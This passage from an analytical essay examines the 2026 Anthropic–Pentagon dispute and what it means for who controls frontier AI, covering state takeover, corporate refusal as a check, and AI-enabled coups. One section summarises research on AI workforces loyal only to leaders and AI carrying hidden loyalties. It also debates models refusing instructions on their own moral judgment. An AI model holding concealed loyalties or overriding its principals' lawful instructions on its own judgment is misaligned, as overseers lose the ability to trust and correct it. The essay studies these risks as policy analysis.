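In all three cases, the company could afford to lose the government's money, and the government eventually found another way to do the work. Anthropic was more exposed than Apple and Google, which were among the richest companies in the world when they refused and had revenue from many products. Anthropic depended almost entirely on one family of models and on computing power it bought from military contractors.

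The Pentagon also had more to lose from losing an AI supplier in 2026 than in 2018. It had built Claude into working systems, and it went to war within days of its break with Anthropic. Google could leave Maven with little disruption in 2018 because its work had just begun. If it had tried to leave several years later, when commanders relied on the platform every day, the Pentagon would have had much more reason to resist.

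## Will such conflicts decide who controls advanced AI?

The Pentagon has replaced Claude, and Anthropic has kept growing, so neither side gained control over AI in general from this fight. Many commentators still treated it as an early version of larger conflicts. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the Trump administration, called it the first major public debate about who should control frontier AI. Some writers expect the state to take control regardless of what companies want, and others fear that companies will agree to whatever the state asks. A third group values a supplier's refusal as a check on officials, while skeptics think the episode matters less than who has the chips and the money. Events since February provide at least a partial test of each view's premises.

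### Will the state take over?

The forecast of a state takeover predates the dispute. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He thought it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalization. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on the Dwarkesh Podcast, quotes him in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* as finding it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

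Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic a few days after the break, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. The full argument for a takeover goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it decisive military power.
2. States do not leave decisive military power in private hands.
3. The US government already has the legal means to take control.
4. Therefore the government will take control of the leading developers.

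Thompson defends the first two premises but not the third, and he thought Hegseth's order went beyond the law. He starts from a comparison Amodei made in January between selling advanced chips to China and "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson argues, the government would have had every reason to destroy it. He concludes that Anthropic can either accept a subordinate position, leaving decisions about use to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

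Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argued that elected leaders should regulate the military because voters can remove them. Thompson agrees but says his own argument is "much more basic and brutal". He predicts that a state with an army will not tolerate an independent power that could one day rival it.

Anthropic's warnings about AI have helped its opponents make this argument. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, describes as ironic Anthropic's earlier argument that frontier AI should be treated like a weapon whose spread governments must control. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's own statements about the threats from frontier models when it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear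 the case.

Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the US military, so the first premise is about where AI is heading. Patel doubts that it is heading toward anything like a bomb. He compares AI to industrialization, which changed the whole economy and also produced chemical weapons and bombers. Free countries responded by restricting particular weapons and dangerous uses, without claiming a right to requisition every factory. This is a good objection to treating all AI as a weapon. It is weaker for models that are unusually good at breaking into computers, and officials already singled out some of those in the Commerce Department's June export order.

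Patel also objects that several companies can build frontier models, so the government can sign a voluntary contract with one of Anthropic's competitors. He accepts that private control would be unacceptable if only one company could build "the robot armies and the superhuman hackers". He and Thompson therefore disagree largely about the future of the market. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models put it ahead of its rivals "by a surprising margin". Even if that was true in June, the Pentagon spent the summer moving its work to those rivals, so any lead was not decisive for the military.

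The second premise is only half true. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of nuclear weapons and the material for them, but private contractors continued to run much of the production. Today a Honeywell subsidiary manages one of the three weapons laboratories. Private companies also build the country's bombers and missiles, but the government has insisted on deciding when to use them.

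It has even tolerated some private limits on use. Ball notes that satellite internet suppliers often exclude particular countries, and that a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. He thinks Anthropic's terms were different because they limited the military's policy more than they described what the product could safely do, and that the Pentagon was probably unwise to accept them. But two administrations accepted them. History therefore supports the conclusion that states will insist on controlling how their armed forces use AI, which is a weaker claim than that they will take over AI companies. Such control would leave those companies close to the subordinate position Thompson offers Anthropic.

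A state can get that kind of control without owning a developer. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a risk it calls "supplier boundary control", in which a company's policies, updates or withdrawal narrow a military's choices. Its remedy is to make models replaceable. It points to public purchasing guidance that already recommends controlling which version is used, keeping the right to return to an earlier one, and testing new versions before installing them. A military that can replace any model within days has much less reason to seize the company that made it.

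On the third premise, existing law would probably not let the government take ownership of a developer, but it gives officials many ways to apply pressure. Patel lists permits for the power plants that data centers need, antitrust enforcement, and federal contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. Officials could use any of these to penalize a developer for refusing, but none would put them in charge of training the next model.

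The takeover argument would look wrong if AI became decisive in a war and the government kept buying it from private owners who set limits on its use. OpenAI's amended surveillance clause is a small example of such a limit, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's models are decisive. Aschenbrenner's dates allow a stricter test. If companies have built artificial general intelligence by the end of 2028 and there is still no government project, he was wrong about how states behave. The lack of a project would be only weak evidence against him if companies hadn't built it by then.

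### Will other companies stop refusing?

Ball was less worried about a formal takeover than about the lesson for other companies. He summarized Hegseth's message to them as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He gave the example of the Pentagon asking Google to sell it the search histories of people all over the world and threatening a supply-chain-risk designation if Google declined. He did not expect that to happen, but he saw no difference in principle between it and the actual case.

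The argument from precedent has three steps:

1. The government can ruin a company that refuses a lawful military use of its product.
2. Other companies will see this and stop refusing.
3. Their safety limits will then last only as long as officials allow.

Losing a contract does not count as ruin here. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who defends Anthropic against its critics, says most people agree that simply ending the contract would have been fine (Effective Altruism Forum). Patel says he would probably have turned the deal down as defense secretary, because a military should not give a supplier it distrusts the power to cut it off. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cancel Starlink service in any war that Congress has not authorized. The Pentagon could not safely rely on Starlink for its communications under such a clause, even though the clause sounds reasonable.

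Ball also describes how the Pentagon could have solved its subcontractor problem without a designation. It could have advised its contractors not to accept policy limits from their suppliers. It could also have written a new procurement clause banning such limits in classified AI work and giving suppliers a deadline to waive them. Either measure would have ended Anthropic's classified business if the company held firm, and would have applied equally to all suppliers. Hegseth chose to punish Anthropic instead, which gives other companies more to fear.

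The dispute did not ruin Anthropic. Adevărul gives figures of about $1.5 trillion and $1.27 trillion for its value around its stock market debut. The figures are inconsistent, because the lower one is for the close of a day on which the shares rose, but either would make Anthropic one of the most valuable companies in the world. In May, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) had called the refusal a significant commercial cost and left open whether other business would make up for it. By November, Anthropic's other business was clearly large enough to absorb the loss.

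Anthropic's survival doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because Judge Lin blocked the boycott within a month and nobody knows what would have happened if cloud providers had obeyed it. A smaller company would have been in much more danger. Suppose a startup earns 60 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and has enough cash for six months. Even the designation that stayed in force could destroy it before the D.C. Circuit ruled, which took more than five months after the court refused a stay.

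The September ruling also gives the government less power than is claimed in the first premise. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says in its rehearing petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. But that power is to exclude a company from Pentagon work, which can ruin a company that depends on such work but not one that sells mostly to the public.

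The threat could weaken as AI spreads. Patel points out that suppliers such as Amazon may soon write most of their software with AI, which would make it hard to keep one developer's model out of Pentagon work. A company that earned 2 percent of its revenue from the military and used Claude in all its products would lose less by giving up its military work than by giving up Claude. If many contractors made that choice, the Pentagon would lose suppliers by excluding a popular model. So far, the contractors we know about, including Palantir, have dropped Claude from their Pentagon work and kept the Pentagon as a customer.

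So far, other developers' behavior fits the second premise fairly well. No other large AI developer is known to have publicly refused the "all lawful uses" clause since February, and eight technology companies had signed agreements for classified networks by May. But they may not have acted out of fear. Google had dropped its pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance a year before the dispute, and any rival had a commercial interest in taking Anthropic's place.

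OpenAI kept some published limits after accepting the Pentagon's general rule, which also counts partly against the premise. Developers may therefore have learned from the precedent to present their limits as agreements about what the law requires and to avoid claiming a right to refuse.

Companies may also respond by avoiding Pentagon work. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* says that Anthropic would have been much better off if it had never sought approval to handle classified material. A developer that draws this conclusion keeps its limits on how its models are used, and the Pentagon loses a possible supplier. Outsiders would find such decisions hard to detect, because companies rarely announce that they have chosen not to bid.

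The last premise leaves out employees, who can also defend a company's limits. Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it hire leading researchers, and Amodei faced strong internal pressure to hold firm, according to Understanding AI. A developer that gave up its limits to please one administration could lose staff it needs more than the contract. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* suggests that taking on the same contracts could be a trap for OpenAI. Pressure from staff matters most at a company whose employees joined because of its stance on safety, and least at one that never took such a stance.

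Some critics also expected the precedent to weaken American AI abroad. Ball argued that foreign governments would see American models as a political risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* added that Chinese open-weight models had already passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing models, and that the US government had not designated any Chinese AI developer a supply chain risk. Chinese models had taken the lead in downloads by the time the designation began, so the designation can't have caused it. Congress had also already told the Pentagon, by other means, to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems, which weakens the comparison with Chinese developers.

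The precedent argument would be much weaker if another large developer publicly rejected a Pentagon term and lost only the contract. It would be stronger if developers began removing limits from their policies for all customers after private talks with officials.

### Refusal as a check on the people in power

The two restrictions look more important to people who fear that AI could help a small group seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, gave the most detailed version of that fear almost a year before the dispute. They were writing about future systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. The argument that defenders of Anthropic can build on their work has four premises:

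1. Anyone who wants to seize power or rule by force now needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do much of those people's work.
3. An AI workforce would obey whoever controls it.
4. A supplier that refuses to provide such a workforce restores part of the check that soldiers and officials used to provide.

The first three premises are close to those of *AI-enabled coups*, which observes that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. Forethought, the research organization that published it, lists three dangers: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. *AI-enabled coups* does not propose the fourth premise. It names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to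 attempt a coup.

Patel comes closer to the fourth premise. He cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. Patel also mentions the East German guards who did not fire on the crowds at the Berlin Wall in 1989. But Petrov was correcting a machine's mistake rather than resisting a tyrant. The Soviet coup of August 1991, which collapsed after special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, is a better example.

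People who refuse an order often fail to stop it. Before the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, one Chinese general refused to lead his troops into Beijing, and the government used other commanders. A refusal stops an order only if whoever gave the order cannot find someone else to carry it out in time. The same is true when an AI supplier refuses, and the Pentagon found replacements for Claude in about seven months.

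Patel's estimate of the cost of watching every security camera in America illustrates the second premise. He assumes 100 million cameras and an AI model that examines one image from each every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million images per camera a year. At 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per image and 10 cents per million tokens, the total is roughly $31 billion a year. Patel thinks the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, which would cut the annual cost to about $300 million two years later.

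The calculation leaves out the work of obtaining, transmitting and storing the footage, and most of those cameras belong to businesses and households. The tenfold fall in price may not continue. But watching 100 million cameras around the clock without AI would take several hundred million workers, so AI would remove that barrier even at a much higher price. Carrying out a coup without soldiers is far harder, because someone or something still has to occupy buildings and use weapons. Current models analyze information, but the people using them still do most of the physical work.

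The third premise depends on how developers train their models. Patel notes that if alignment meant only following instructions, success would produce an army of perfectly obedient AI workers. He would prefer models that have a robust moral sense and can refuse instructions, though he admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". A commander would have good reason to fear a model that might reject a lawful order because of a mistaken moral judgment.

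Where a model runs affects how useful a supplier's refusal can be. Anthropic could not turn Claude off after delivering it, so a group of officers with a copy on their own computers would not need the company's further cooperation. The supplier would have to act as a check before delivery, by declining to sell the model or by training it to refuse. OpenAI's cloud arrangement lets the company intervene later, which makes it a stronger check on the government and also gives it more power over the government.

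Open-weight models make a company's refusal an even weaker check. Schneier on Security reports that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of them. Patel expects open models to be capable enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest, even if the three leading companies all refuse to help. A refusal might therefore delay such a program by a year or so. The delay could be valuable if Congress used it to pass a law, but otherwise does little good.

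Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one company with a hidden loyalty cannot control everything. But having several providers also makes it easier for officials to replace one that refuses, so all of them would have to refuse to stop a disloyal government. The other remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose, such as audits for secret loyalties and rules on how governments may use AI, don't depend on any company's refusal.

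#### The company as the danger

A developer powerful enough to restrain the state could itself become a danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January, Amodei warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that attacks could kill millions of people. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him and that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", because they control large data centers and train the models. If he is right about the companies, the public has as much reason to ask who supervises Anthropic as who supervises the Pentagon.

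Thompson thinks Amodei wants the power of closed AI systems for himself, and Thompson would rather the US government had it. Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War* later summarized Thompson's view that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives the company license to favor its business and even challenge the government. Even if sincere, that belief would not make such a company easier to supervise.

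Academic critics have raised the problem more sympathetically. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting "more forcefully than any major AI company has resisted any government", but argues that such resistance cannot replace democratic governance. According to the paper, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's constitution does not govern military deployments. Citizens could not learn from that document how the military's version was meant to behave.

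These warnings show that much is at stake, but not which controller is safer. Patel thinks nobody is qualified to manage the development of superintelligence, and that the failings of private companies don't make the White House a better choice. He worries more about the state because AI adds to the power people already have, and the state already has the police and the army. The June export order supports his view for now, because Anthropic has no comparable power over the government. That could change if a government's security forces came to depend on one company's AI.

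Patel is also skeptical of the regulation Anthropic has advocated, because officials could interpret a term like "autonomy risk" to cover any model that refuses an unlawful order, and could call a model that criticizes tariffs manipulative. He admits that the strongest objection to his view is that such a powerful technology can't go entirely unregulated, and says he doesn't know how to design rules that officials wouldn't abuse. He favors laws against specific harmful uses, including by the government.

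Many of the writers who disagree about Anthropic agree on that last point. Thompson wants new laws to deal with AI surveillance. Gruber (2026), a technology columnist replying to him, says that Congress has been missing from the affair. Rosen (2026), an Oxford researcher on technology policy, writes in *Expert Comment* that failures of governance are to blame and that their consequences reach well beyond Washington. Ball warns readers not to equate democratic control with government control. Voters have little control, for example, over an executive branch that acts on its own unpublished reading of the law.

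They disagree about what a company should do until Congress acts. Ball says people who care about an outcome no longer turn to legislation first, because it may take 15 years. In a later essay, Amodei points out that AI can advance enormously in the several years Congress may need. Thompson thinks relying on an executive in the meantime leads toward despotism, and neither side has a good answer to the other.

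The case for refusal as a check would be weaker if officials could always replace a supplier before its refusal delayed anything important. The move away from Claude is some evidence that they can, although the public does not know whether the Pentagon ever wanted Claude for surveillance or autonomous killing. The broader fear of AI-enabled coups would weaken if militaries adopted far more capable AI and still needed as many people who could refuse an order as they did before.

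### A contract quarrel, after all?

Skeptics can accept much of this and still doubt that the dispute was important. Few commentators defend the whole deflationary argument, but its parts are common:

1. The dispute came from bad relations between one company and one administration.
2. Its effects will fade when the people involved leave.
3. Chips, capital and talent matter more to the control of AI than contract terms do.

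Good evidence supports the first premise. Ball writes that several architects of President Biden's AI policy joined Anthropic right after Biden's term, and that the Trump administration saw the company as a political enemy, probably correctly. Relations worsened when Anthropic asked Palantir, a software vendor, about the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Officials monitoring the raid reportedly had Claude on their screens. A Palantir executive took the questions as disapproval and told the Pentagon, according to a Semafor report that Thompson quotes. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* argues that anyone at Anthropic had good reason to ask, given how much Trump and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had said publicly about the raid.

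Schneier on Security also criticizes Anthropic's stand as "primarily posturing". Anthropic had partnered with Palantir in 2024 and then entered an agreement with the Pentagon, so it knew what kind of customers it had. The criticism is fair as a comment on the company's public image, but it does not explain why Anthropic kept refusing when it thought this could cost it billions of dollars, unless it expected the publicity to be worth even more.

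The quarrel also had a cause that didn't depend on personal hostility. Hegseth's January strategy required every AI supplier to accept "any lawful use" terms. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls the principle legitimate and the strategy for enforcing it terrible. That distinction seems right. Personal hostility helps explain the boycott and the insults, but the disagreement over who sets the limits on AI use could return under a Democratic president and a conservative supplier, as in Patel's example of Musk and Starlink.

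The second premise is doubtful because the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 does not expire when Hegseth leaves office. A new administration could drop the designation in a day, but it might hesitate to give up the power.

The third premise is largely true. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a survey of how AI companies depend on each other, lists Anthropic's dispute with the government as one relationship among many. It also lists Google's $2.7 billion deal with the chatbot company Character.AI. Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders and core researchers, while the company remained nominally independent. A source quoted in the survey says this structure let Google avoid the filing thresholds of US merger law. Google thus gained control of a leading research team without a public fight.

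Chips matter for similar reasons, though governments cannot control them completely. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Chinese company Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. If a company can build a competitive model without American hardware, the US government's influence over American suppliers won't determine who has advanced AI abroad.

Conflicts like this one still matter alongside chips and capital, because governments can use them to restrict a developer's access to both. Hegseth's boycott, for example, threatened Anthropic's computing supply. A developer's stand on military work also affects which talented people want to work there. If the courts had let the boycott stand, a dispute over two contract terms could therefore have changed who controlled a leading developer.

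The clearest test of the skeptics' view will come when different people are in charge. If a later administration fights another American developer over the same kind of limits, the 2026 dispute was more than a personal quarrel. If the Pentagon and Anthropic settle, and the government threatens no other American developer in this way for years, the skeptics will have been mostly right.
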